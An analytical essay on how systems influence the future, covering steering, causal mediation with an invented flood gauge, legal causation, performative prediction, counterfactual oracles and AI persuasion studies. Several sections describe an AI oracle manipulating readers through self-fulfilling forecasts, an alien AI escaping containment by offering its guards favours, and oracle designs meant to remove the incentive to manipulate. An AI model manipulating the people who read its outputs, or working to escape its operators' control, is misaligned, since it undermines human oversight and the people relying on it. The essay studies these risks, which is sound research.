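Flint uses a satellite as an example of a system that does not steer. Far above the atmosphere, it can circle the Earth for centuries without fuel or commands, so it has more autonomy of operation than any rover. But if something knocks it into a slightly different orbit, it has no tendency to return, so there is no target set.

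A system can therefore run unaided for a very long time without steering anything. If engineers fitted the satellite with thrusters that corrected its orbit automatically, it would steer until the fuel ran out. The Clock of the Long Now is supposed to do something similar with its noon correction, but it corrects only its own time. The tree steers mainly its own growth, and the program steers one number in a computer's memory. None of them brings the wider world to a narrow set of outcomes, which is what steering the future would require. Whether anything could do that without gathering information or being an agent is a separate question.

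### What counts as a small target

The definition requires the target set to be much smaller than the basin, but it does not specify how to compare their sizes. The comparison needs a measure, such as length. Counting configurations does not work if position is continuous, because there are infinitely many points both on the slopes of a valley and in the last centimetre at the bottom. If the valley is 100 metres wide and the ball always comes to rest within a strip one centimetre wide, the basin is 10,000 times as large as the target.

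However, the result depends on which features of the system one includes. Some of Flint's readers noticed that one can exploit this by adding to any program a thousand useless variables that it resets to zero at every step. The basin then contains every possible combination of values for these variables, while the target contains only one. The program now counts as an extremely powerful optimizer, although it does nothing useful that it did not do before.

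The billiard table has the same problem. It is robust if one describes it by the speeds of the balls, because friction eventually brings them all to rest, however fast they were moving and however often someone interferes. Flint says that the table is not robust in any dimension, but this is only true of where the balls stop.

The standard way to measure such sets in physics is, roughly, to count the microscopic arrangements of all the particles. On this measure nothing would ever count as steering, because by the second law of thermodynamics the number of possible arrangements of an isolated system does not shrink. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, for example, its energy turns into heat in the ground and the air, and their molecules can then be arranged in more ways than before.

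Flint discusses a related worry that any sealed system will eventually decay into a uniform gas. He suggests assuming an outside energy source, or saying that a system steers only up to some time *T*. Either would deal with the decay but not with the counting. One could also use the simplest description of the system, but people can disagree about which is simplest.

It seems better to accept that a system steers some features of the world and not others, and to name those features before looking at what the system does. The same applies to autonomy. Once the features are fixed, some systems can be compared without a measure. A valley with a good robot in it can bring a ball to the bottom from every position where the valley alone could, and also from behind a barrier. Its basin, the set of starting positions from which the ball reaches the bottom, contains the basin of the valley alone,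 so it is at least as large on any measure. When neither basin contains the other, the ranking depends on what we choose to look at. For the future of life, it is sensible to look at things like the climate or which species survive, rather than the positions of molecules.

Another check is to disturb a system and see whether it returns, which is often more informative than calculating how small the target is. The AI researcher Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap suggests this check. A cap keeps water inside a bottle, and the inside of the bottle is a tiny part of all the space where the water could be. But the cap isn't steering the water into that small target, because it does nothing to bring back water that is outside.

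The table below applies all five definitions to five of Flint's cases, including a team of builders. Flint imagines the builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall during the night, they put it back in the morning. Leverage here means the repaired version, which requires the result to be similar each time. The table also shows that steering does not guarantee leverage, even though steering is the stronger claim about what a system does.

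| | Reid: will, and the ability to do otherwise | Russell: intended effects | Effect | Leverage | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders with a blueprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a change to the blueprint | Yes, towards the finished house |
| Robot moving a ball | No | Only if its goal counts as an intention | Yes | Yes, through a few bits of memory | Yes, towards the position in its goal |
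| Tree | No | No | Yes | Little when grown, more as a single cell | Yes, towards its own full size |
| Satellite without thrusters | No | No | Yes | Little, since a small push gives a similar orbit | No |
| Moving billiard balls | No | No | Yes | No, although they are very sensitive | Not towards any arrangement, but towards rest |

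## When an effect runs through people

A coal-fired power station warms the climate whether or not anybody notices, but a storm warning saves lives only if people hear it and take shelter. Effect, leverage and steering describe how much the future depends on a system, and they apply equally to both cases. So finding out whether people mediate an effect requires tracing the steps that lead from the system to the effect.

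A causal graph helps with this. Let S be the system, H what people do, and Y the outcome:

S → H → Y

S → Y

An arrow means that changing the thing at its tail can change the thing at its head. Only the upper route passes through people. The storm warning has only the upper route, and the station's warming of the climate has only the lower one. Many systems have both, and working out how much of the effect comes through each takes some care.

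### Direct and indirect effects

The definitions below follow Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), though *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea of a controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. In the formulas, S is 1 if the system is present and 0 if it is absent. Y(s, h) is the outcome when the system is in state s and people do h, and H(s) is what people would do if the system were in state s. Each effect is an average over many cases.

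| | What changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | The system, with people responding as they normally would | Y(1, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0)) |
| Controlled direct effect | The system, while people's response stays fixed at a chosen h | Y(1, h) − Y(0, h) |
| Natural direct effect | The system, while people behave as they would have without it | Y(1, H(0)) − Y(0, H(0)) |
| Natural indirect effect | Only people's behaviour, which becomes what it would have been with the system | Y(0, H(1)) − Y(0, H(0)) |

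Pearl gives the example of a firm that makes a decision its competitor might react to. If the firm keeps the decision secret, the result is the natural direct effect, because the competitor carries on as before. If the firm never carries out the decision but bluffs the competitor into believing that it has, the result is the natural indirect effect.

Now consider an invented river gauge above a small town. When the water rises, the gauge alerts an operator, who can open the main floodgates. It also moves a small gate by itself. Without the gauge, the operator notices the danger and acts with probability 0.2. With it, the probability is 0.9. The chance that the town stays dry depends on both:

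| | Operator does not act | Operator acts |
|---|---|---|
| No gauge | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Gauge | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The total effect is the difference between the town's chances with and without the gauge:

- without the gauge: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24
- with the gauge: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85
- total effect: 0.85 − 0.24 = 0.61

The gauge has two controlled direct effects, one for each thing the operator might do. If the operator does nothing, the gauge raises the town's chances by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. If the operator acts, the gauge raises them by only 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90.

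The natural direct effect is an average of these two numbers, weighted by how often the operator would have acted without the gauge:

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

To calculate the natural indirect effect, we remove the gauge and its small gate but let the operator act as often as if the alert had come. The town then stays dry with probability 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.73. Subtracting the original probability of 0.24 gives an indirect effect of 0.49.

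These calculations assume that nothing else connects the operator's behaviour with the flood. In a real town, heavy rain would make the operator more likely to act and the town more likely to flood, so one would have to compare days with similar rainfall.

### Why the parts do not sum to the whole

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.75, which is 0.14 more than the total effect, because the small gate and the operator partly do the same job. The gate is worth 0.30 when the operator does nothing but only 0.10 when the operator acts, a difference of 0.20. The alert makes the operator act in an extra 70% of cases, and 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14.

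The natural direct effect measures the gate's value while the operator still acts rarely, and the natural indirect effect measures the operator's value while there is no gate. Each therefore leaves out the overlap. One can avoid this by adding the two parts of the gauge in turn:

- Alert first: the alert adds 0.49, and the gate then adds 0.12.
- Gate first: the gate adds 0.26, and the alert then adds 0.35.

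Both orders give 0.61, in line with a general result that Pearl proves. But about 80% of the effect runs through the operator if one adds the alert first, and about 57% if one adds the gate first. Neither order is more correct. A claim that a system works "mostly" through people may therefore be neither definitely true nor definitely false, even when every probability is known exactly. In linear systems, where a change in the system has the same effect whatever people do, the problem disappears and the parts sum to the whole.

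Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, which helps only if the patient takes aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without treatment the patient would not take the aspirin it needs to work. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers with the treatment and not without it. A gate that stays locked until an operator responds to an alert would be similar. The whole effect would come from the gauge and the operator together, so the two zeros would not show that either was useless.

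The two kinds of direct effect also measure power under different conditions. The controlled direct effect with the operator inactive, 0.30, is what the gauge would do for the town if nobody acted, which makes it the relevant measure for a world without people. The natural direct effect, 0.26, is what the gauge adds when people carry on as they would have without it. It measures how much power a system has today without people responding to it.

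### Cutting the wires

Suppose an engineer disconnects the small gate. The gauge can now only alert the operator, so the lower row of the table becomes 0.10 and 0.80, the same as the upper row. Both controlled direct effects and the natural direct effect fall to zero. The total effect is now 0.49, and all of it runs through the operator.

Flint describes the Curiosity rover as being in this situation in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*. But an indirect effect can still be large. The disconnected gauge roughly triples the town's chance of staying dry, from 0.24 to 0.73. If "power" means effect, the gauge has power, though only through people.

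If the engineer cuts the alert wire and leaves the gate connected, the operator acts with probability 0.2 again. The natural indirect effect is then zero, and the total effect of 0.26 is all direct.

The gauge is an easy case because it has two wires. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention in practice. Even with the gauge, cutting the alert wire would not isolate the direct effect if the operator could see the small gate move. It is hard to imagine any intervention that would leave something like a currency or a religion in place while everyone behaved as if it had never existed.

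### When a decision breaks the chain

The graph treats the operator like any other component. It includes the probability that the operator acts, but does not show whether the operator understood the situation or had a choice. Those questions matter a great deal to lawyers. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first person of responsibility for what follows. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act, and say it breaks the chain of causation.

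The phrase "breaking the chain of causation" is misleading, because the earlier act usually remains a cause in the ordinary sense. In his encyclopedia entry "Causation in the Law", John Gardner explains that courts traditionally work in two stages. They first ask whether the defendant's act contributed to the outcome, usually by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. Then they ask whether the contribution was of the right kind to make the defendant responsible. A new intervening act matters only at the second stage, and it does not have to be a human act. If an ambulance carrying a stabbing victim falls into a river because a bridge collapses, the attacker is unlikely to be responsible for the drowning, even though the victim was in the ambulance because of the stabbing.

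In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords ruled that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies. On the causal graph, the supply still affects the death through the user's decision. This is consistent with the ruling, which settles who is to blame for the death rather than what the death depended on. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) reports that Glanville Williams, a jurist who defended the principle behind the ruling, denied that the principle was a scientific theory about the universe, since researchers can and do study the causes of human behaviour.

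Courts do not apply the principle consistently, even to careful decisions. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over a former partner, leaving him in constant pain with no prospect of recovery. He eventually asked Belgian doctors to end his life. They judged his request voluntary and well considered and gave him a lethal injection. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the Court of Appeal allowed the murder charge to go to the jury, which had to decide whether his suicide was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

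The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the assumption that an act belongs either to the person who performs it or to whoever caused it. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he thought that the more predictable a reaction is, the less it breaks the causal connection, and that the strength of the first person's stimulus also matters. The article argues that this explains cases like Wallace better than Hart and Honoré's formula does, because it took extreme suffering to make the victim want to die.

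Both of Feinberg's considerations have a counterpart in the gauge example. The 0.9 corresponds to how expectable the operator's reaction is, and the gap between 0.2 and 0.9 corresponds to the strength of the stimulus. A system's indirect power depends on the gap. If the operator would have acted with probability 0.9 without the alert, the reaction would be just as expectable, but the alert would have had no effect on it.

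Andrew Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice, have good empirical support as an account of how people pick out causes. Gardner doubts that a human being is causally special from the point of view of physics, but he leaves open whether distinctions that historians and lawyers draw might still be genuinely causal. The answer doesn't change what the future depends on, because the effect requires the person's decision whether or not that decision also counts as a new beginning.

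### Reflexes and deception

Suppose the gauge's siren is so loud that the operator jumps and knocks the lever that opens the floodgates. This is not a free or deliberate act, so on Hart and Honoré's view it would not break the causal chain. Courts have gone further and attributed to defendants almost any immediate reaction by a victim to a situation the defendant created. Yet the effect still runs through a person, since it depends on the operator being there and hearing the siren, even though the operator makes no decision.

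Many cases fall between a reflex and a calm decision. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer returns fire and kills the hostage, the gunman can be responsible for the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the officer's shot can be voluntary, and careless enough to justify a civil claim for negligence, so it is hard to call it unfree. A test for human mediation should not depend on settling how free the officer was.

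Deception creates a different problem, because a deceived person may deliberate carefully about a situation that does not exist. Gardner describes a government department that tricks young offenders into thinking they are supposed to vandalise some yachts. In criminal law they would be its "innocent agents", and the department would count as having caused the damage directly. On the causal graph, however, the route to the damage still runs through what the offenders believe and do. Similarly, if the operator opens the floodgates because the gauge gives a false reading, the operator is on the route just as much as if the reading were true.

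It can even be hard to tell whether someone was deceived about anything relevant. In the *Field* case, the defendant had secretly drugged Peter Farquhar for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending it to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink was informed only if he knew of this intention. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose false friend promises to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the swimmer is mistaken about how dangerous the swim is, whereas Farquhar knew exactly what he was drinking. It would instead base the defendant's responsibility on his long campaign of manipulation and his intention to kill. According to the Court of Appeal's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026), the Criminal Cases Review Commission,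 which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, later referred the case back to the court, partly because of a new argument that the judge had misdirected the jury about causation.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the graph. A system that reliably fooled everyone would have great power over the future, and people might be unable to resist it, but that power would still depend on the people it fooled.

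### The landmine

Someone walks across a field, steps on a buried landmine and dies. The mine's effect may seem to run through what people do, because the mine would not have exploded if the person had not stepped on it.

The graph shows why the mine's effect does not run through people. An effect does so only if both arrows on the upper route exist, from S to H and from H to Y. The walker did not know about the mine and would have taken the same path without it, so there is no arrow from the mine (S) to the step (H). Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that somebody crosses the field on a given day, with or without the mine, and that the mine kills anyone who does. The natural direct effect on the chance of a death is then 0.3, and the natural indirect effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is zero if nobody crosses and 1 if somebody does, so a death requires someone to be there but does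 not require anyone to respond to the mine. The explosion itself does not require a person, since a cow could also set off the mine.

The law has a close parallel. Gardner notes that killing someone with a spring-gun or man-trap, which the victim sets off, counts as direct killing even if the mechanism leaves something to chance.

A minefield can also affect people indirectly. Once they know or suspect that there are mines, they stop farming the land and find other paths. Mines can kill people who don't know about them, but this indirect effect depends entirely on what people believe, so a convincing warning sign on an empty field could produce it too.

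Human mediation requires that the system change what people notice, decide or do, and that this change affect the outcome. It is not enough for a human action to be somewhere among the causes.

### People who could have stepped in

Suppose the gauge's small gate starts to move because of a fault, and an operator who could stop it with a switch does nothing. The operator's failure to prevent the resulting flood does not seem enough to say that the flood ran through the operator. If it were enough, almost every effect on Earth would run through people. A forest fire, for example, would be humanly mediated whenever a fire brigade could have put it out.

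Philosophers disagree about whether failures to act can be causes. Gardner cites Michael Moore's view that omissions are not things and so cannot cause anything, and replies that this assumes a narrow idea of what a thing is. English criminal courts can hold people responsible for omissions if they had a duty to act, but proving causation can be difficult. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *Broughton*, in which a man failed to get effective help for his girlfriend after she reacted badly to a drug at a festival. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at about 90%. The Court of Appeal overturned the man's manslaughter conviction because this left a realistic possibility that she would have died even with that treatment.

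The test for human mediation is the same as for the landmine. If the operator would have done nothing with or without the fault, the fault did not change what the operator did, and the flood is a direct effect. But a system can make people less likely to act. Suppose the gauge has no gate and shows a reassuring reading while the river rises, so the operator never acts. The town's chance of staying dry falls from 0.24 to 0.10. That loss of 0.14 is entirely human-mediated, even though the operator did nothing.

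People who could intervene still limit a system's power, because its effects last only as long as they leave it alone. In the terms of Flint's *The ground of optimization*, their intervention would be a perturbation, and a system that could withstand it would be more robust. Whether people could stop the system is a separate question from whether it needs them to have its effect.

### Where the system ends

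In the gauge example, the operator was outside the system, but the definitions don't require this. Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable *in the model* mediates, and he notes that a coarse-grained model may show a direct link where a more detailed one would show people in between. If we leave the operator out of the graph, the gauge's effect of 0.61 becomes entirely direct, even though the river and the town haven't changed.

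If the operator is part of the system, removing the system means removing both the gauge and the operator. The town then stays dry with probability 0.10, so the effect of having both is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. (This equals the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects only by coincidence.) Where the system's boundary is drawn therefore affects both the size of the system's effect and whether that effect runs through people.

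The same applies to a bailiff who seizes a debtor's car on a court's orders. The seizure is a direct effect of the justice system as a whole, but an indirect effect of the judge and the court's records alone. The claim that an effect runs through people is therefore incomplete until one specifies where the system ends.

To test Flint's contrast between the courts and the rover, we should draw the boundary in the same way for both. If we exclude all people, the courts are just buildings, files and computers, which cannot seize a car, and the rover cannot publish a paper. If we include everyone who works for them, both have humans among their building blocks.

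Hart and Honoré's principle suggests a reason for preferring the wider boundary. The principle does not apply to a second person who is "acting in concert" with the first, since their acts form part of one undertaking. By analogy, we could count people as part of a system if they carry out its instructions, and as outside it if they decide for themselves what to do with its output. The bailiff and the engineers who drive the rover would be inside, while the debtor and a scientist at another university who downloads the rover's data would be outside. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a bank that freezes an account because a court tells it to.

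With this boundary, the justice system has some direct effects on people outside it, since the bailiff can take the car whether or not the debtor agrees. The Mars programme has direct effects on Mars, where the rover drills holes and leaves tracks, but on Earth it mainly provides information, which outsiders can ignore. But most of a court's influence also runs through outsiders, who pay their debts and keep their contracts partly because they expect the courts to enforce them.

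Flint's contrast therefore holds, but it does not support his conclusion. The courts have more power than the rover because they can compel people, whereas the rover can only inform them. This difference remains if we add the Mars programme's staff to the rover, so the rover's lack of human building-blocks cannot explain it. Engineers built the rover to collect information for people, and a machine with that purpose would work mainly through people no matter how long it could run without them.

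## Systems that change the future only when people observe and act

A machine that only informs people can still have considerable power, even though they can ignore the information. Its power depends on how they react. A mineral analysis may interest a few hundred geologists, while a forecast could cause a run on a bank.

### The rover and the clock

Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* gives no example of a rover's influence, but Spirit, an older NASA rover than Curiosity, provides one. After one of its wheels stopped turning in 2006, Spirit dragged it through the soil. In 2007, the rover's instruments showed that some of the soil the wheel had exposed was about 90% silica. On Earth, hot springs and volcanic steam leave deposits like this, often in places full of microbes. The geologists Steven Ruff and Jack Farmer later found that the Martian silica resembled deposits from hot springs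 in Chile. In 2017, the scientists advising NASA on where to land its next rover, Perseverance, put Spirit's site on a shortlist of three. NASA chose one of the others, Jezero Crater.

Every step after the measurement depended on people. Geologists had to interpret the silica, other scientists had to find the interpretation interesting, and officials could still reject the site. Spirit's finding changed which landing sites they considered, but probably not where Perseverance landed. If NASA had chosen the silica site, a jammed wheel would have changed the destination of a mission costing more than two billion dollars.

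Stewart Brand, who helped found the Long Now Foundation, hoped that the Clock of the Long Now would change how people think about time, as photographs of Earth from space had changed how they think about the environment. The clock may have some of this effect on people who only read about it. It doesn't have to work, since visitors who wrongly believed that it had kept time for centuries would presumably be just as impressed.

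### A message from space

A radio message from another civilisation would be only a recording until somebody decoded it. Hippke and Learned (2018) ask in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* whether people could decode such a message safely.

If the message were short enough to print on paper, it could do harm only through its meaning. An announcement that the senders would blow up the Sun tomorrow might cause panic whether or not it was true, and a longer text might demoralise people. A government could perhaps contain a message that one observatory received once, but not one that kept repeating, because amateurs could pick it up too.

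Reading a complex message would probably require a computer. The senders might have compressed it, for example, and the instructions for decompressing it would be a program. Whoever ran that program would be running code they did not understand.

Hippke and Learned imagine that a message contains an alien AI, which a government runs on an isolated computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still offer its guards things they want, such as a cure for a dying daughter. News of the AI might leak, and people might campaign for its release. They argue that the AI will get free at some point because its chance of escape is never zero in any period.

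The last step does not follow, because the total risk depends on whether the yearly chance of escape falls over time. If the chance were 1% every year, the total would reach about 63% over a century. But if the guards learned from experience and halved the yearly chance each year, the total would stay below 2% however long they kept the computer running. The argument does show that nobody could be certain of containing the AI. Hippke and Learned conclude that people would have to destroy a complex message or accept some risk. They strongly recommend reading it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefits are large.

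A text affects the future only through people who read it and respond. A program needs someone to start it, but if it then gained control of other machines, its later effects might not depend on anyone's response.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about people can change what those people do, whereas weather forecasts don't change the weather. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

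The idea is older than machine learning. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) traces it to economic sociology, where the standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options (contracts that let people buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie later distinguished between using a model, changing one's behaviour because of it, and changing the world so that it resembles the model.

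A forecast can also make itself false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict a patient's risk of a disease partly to prevent it.

An invented example makes the feedback easier to follow. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a run on a certain kind of bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast frightens depositors, so when the forecast is *p*, the true chance becomes

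*q* = 0.10 + 0.6 × *p*

A forecaster who publishes 0.10 raises the true chance to 0.16. After watching many such banks, the forecaster notices the error and publishes 0.16, which raises the true chance to 0.196. The forecasts continue like this:

0.10 → 0.16 → 0.196 → 0.218 → … → 0.25

The forecasts settle at 0.25 because 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the world that results from publishing it.

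The forecaster now has an excellent record, since a quarter of these banks suffer runs, as predicted. But without the forecasts, only a tenth would have. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which means roughly that no practical test could tell them apart. A good track record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster isn't influencing what it predicts.

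The forecasts also reach 0.25 from other starting points. If the forecaster begins at 0.90, the next forecasts are 0.64 and 0.484, and they keep falling towards 0.25. This is steering in Flint's sense, although neither the forecaster nor the depositors are aiming for 0.25. But the forecaster and the depositors do the steering together. If depositors stopped reacting, the true chance would stay at 0.10.

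Repeated updating does not always lead to a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a class of well-behaved scoring rules, updating converges to a single stable forecast if outcomes are not too sensitive to the forecast. In the bank example with squared errors, the sensitivity is 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, so updating converges. They also describe a case in which an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below a half and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecaster who keeps updating in this case alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could fall into a similar cycle if it sent every driver to whichever road had been empty the day before.

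### When the scoring rewards influence

A stable forecast does not always get the best score. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average penalty for the bank above and for a weaker bank whose true chance of a run is 0.30 + 0.6 × *p*.

| | Forecast of 0 | Stable forecast | Forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
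| Stronger bank: chance of a run | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Stronger bank: average penalty | 0.10 | 0.1875 | 0.30 |
| Weaker bank: chance of a run | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Weaker bank: average penalty | 0.30 | 0.1875 | 0.10 |

For the stronger bank, the forecaster does best by publishing a 0% chance of a run. This is inaccurate, because a tenth of such banks still suffer runs, but it keeps depositors calm and makes the outcome easier to predict. For the weaker bank, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which frightens depositors and raises the chance of a run to 90%. The same rule rewards both forecasts because it takes no account of whether a run is good or bad.

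In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the characters have a machine that is meant to predict as accurately as possible, and they realise that it could interfere with the world. For instance, if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and make them rise.

The machine doesn't have to plan any of this. If its training keeps whichever methods have predicted best, and people tend to act on its predictions, methods that produce self-fulfilling predictions may survive by chance. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes another way it could happen. The machine first predicts what would happen if it had crashed. It then predicts what would happen if it published that prediction, and repeats this step, getting closer to a fixed point each time. In the bank example, its prediction would rise from 0.10 to nearly 0.25 before it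 published anything.

### An oracle that scores only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design that removes the incentive to influence people. An oracle in their sense is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it will try to escape its operators' control and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

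1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process determines whether anyone will see it.
3. In most cases people see it, but only after they have switched the oracle off with a reward of zero.
4. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

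In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it, *F* is the true value, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule that gives an honest estimate the highest expected reward. Only hidden answers can be rewarded, so the oracle does best by estimating what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

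This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but the answers can still influence them. In the bank example, the oracle would answer 0.10, and people who read this would raise the chance of a run to 0.16. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. So if the network correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. If the network had been updated repeatedly on published results, its prediction for this company would have settled at 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

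People sometimes want the counterfactual answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that will turn out to be false because people act on them. For that purpose, it helps to know what would happen if nobody received a warning. The paper also proposes a variant in which the answer disappears only in an imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues proposed, relies on a similar idea.

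The design works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring and people can learn the true answer without the oracle. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

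Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list they consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people, but its choice of answer can still decide the outcome. If the oracle names a stock as the one that will rise most, investors may buy it and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle could make an unlikely outcome likely just by giving it as the answer.

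### Measuring how far a system moves people

The constant 0.6 in the bank example is invented, but researchers have measured comparable reactions in real markets. Hardt and colleagues introduced a quantity called performative power in *Performative Power* (2022). A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes it as a platform's ability to steer a population. One compares what each person does now with what they would do if the platform took some other action, and averages the difference over everyone. Performative power is the largest average that any of the actions under consideration could produce:

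*P* = max over actions *f* of the average of dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))

Here *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z_f*(*u*) is what they would do under action *f*, and dist measures how different the two are. This measure is closer to effect than to leverage, because it does not compare the size of the change in behaviour with the size of the platform's action.

*Performative Power* applies the definition to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first increased its clicks by 21%, but this was only 4.8 more clicks per thousand appearances, on top of about 23.3 in the second slot. This effect is a lower bound on the firm's power, because the firm may be able to do more than swap two slots.

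Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran an experiment on web search. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results while they used the web normally. The researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks to measure how much attention a search engine can redirect by changing only the order of its results.

Search results can change what people click more easily than what they think. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that different arrangements of results on debated topics changed what people clicked, but not how they assessed the results. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), American participants rated their agreement with a claim from −3 to 3, used a search engine with manipulated results, and then rated the claim again.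 There were 200 evaluations for each of two collections of documents. The slant of the results helped predict how people's opinions changed only when they had clicked through to the articles, in which case it explained nearly half of the variation. This suggests that a search engine has much less power over people who don't open the articles it shows them.

### Persuasion

Search engines arrange what other people have written, but a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. A chatbot instructed to persuade someone is an agent in a narrow sense, since it chooses its messages based on the replies. But it can act only through what people decide, so persuasion experiments help show how large such effects can be.

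*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

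| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen and prepared for the issues, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

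The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at recognizing when a persuader was giving them false information.

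In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

However, most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. An AI system that had to find its own audience might struggle to hold people's attention for that long. These results are good evidence that a machine can change what people think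 and do when they engage with it, but weaker evidence of how much influence it would have in everyday life.

### When people supply the plan

A persuader works on people who may not share its aim, but a tool can also have an enormous effect through people who want to use it. People can already plan and understand power, so the machine might only have to supply the capability. Many worries about AI instead concern a single system that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would help it carry them out.

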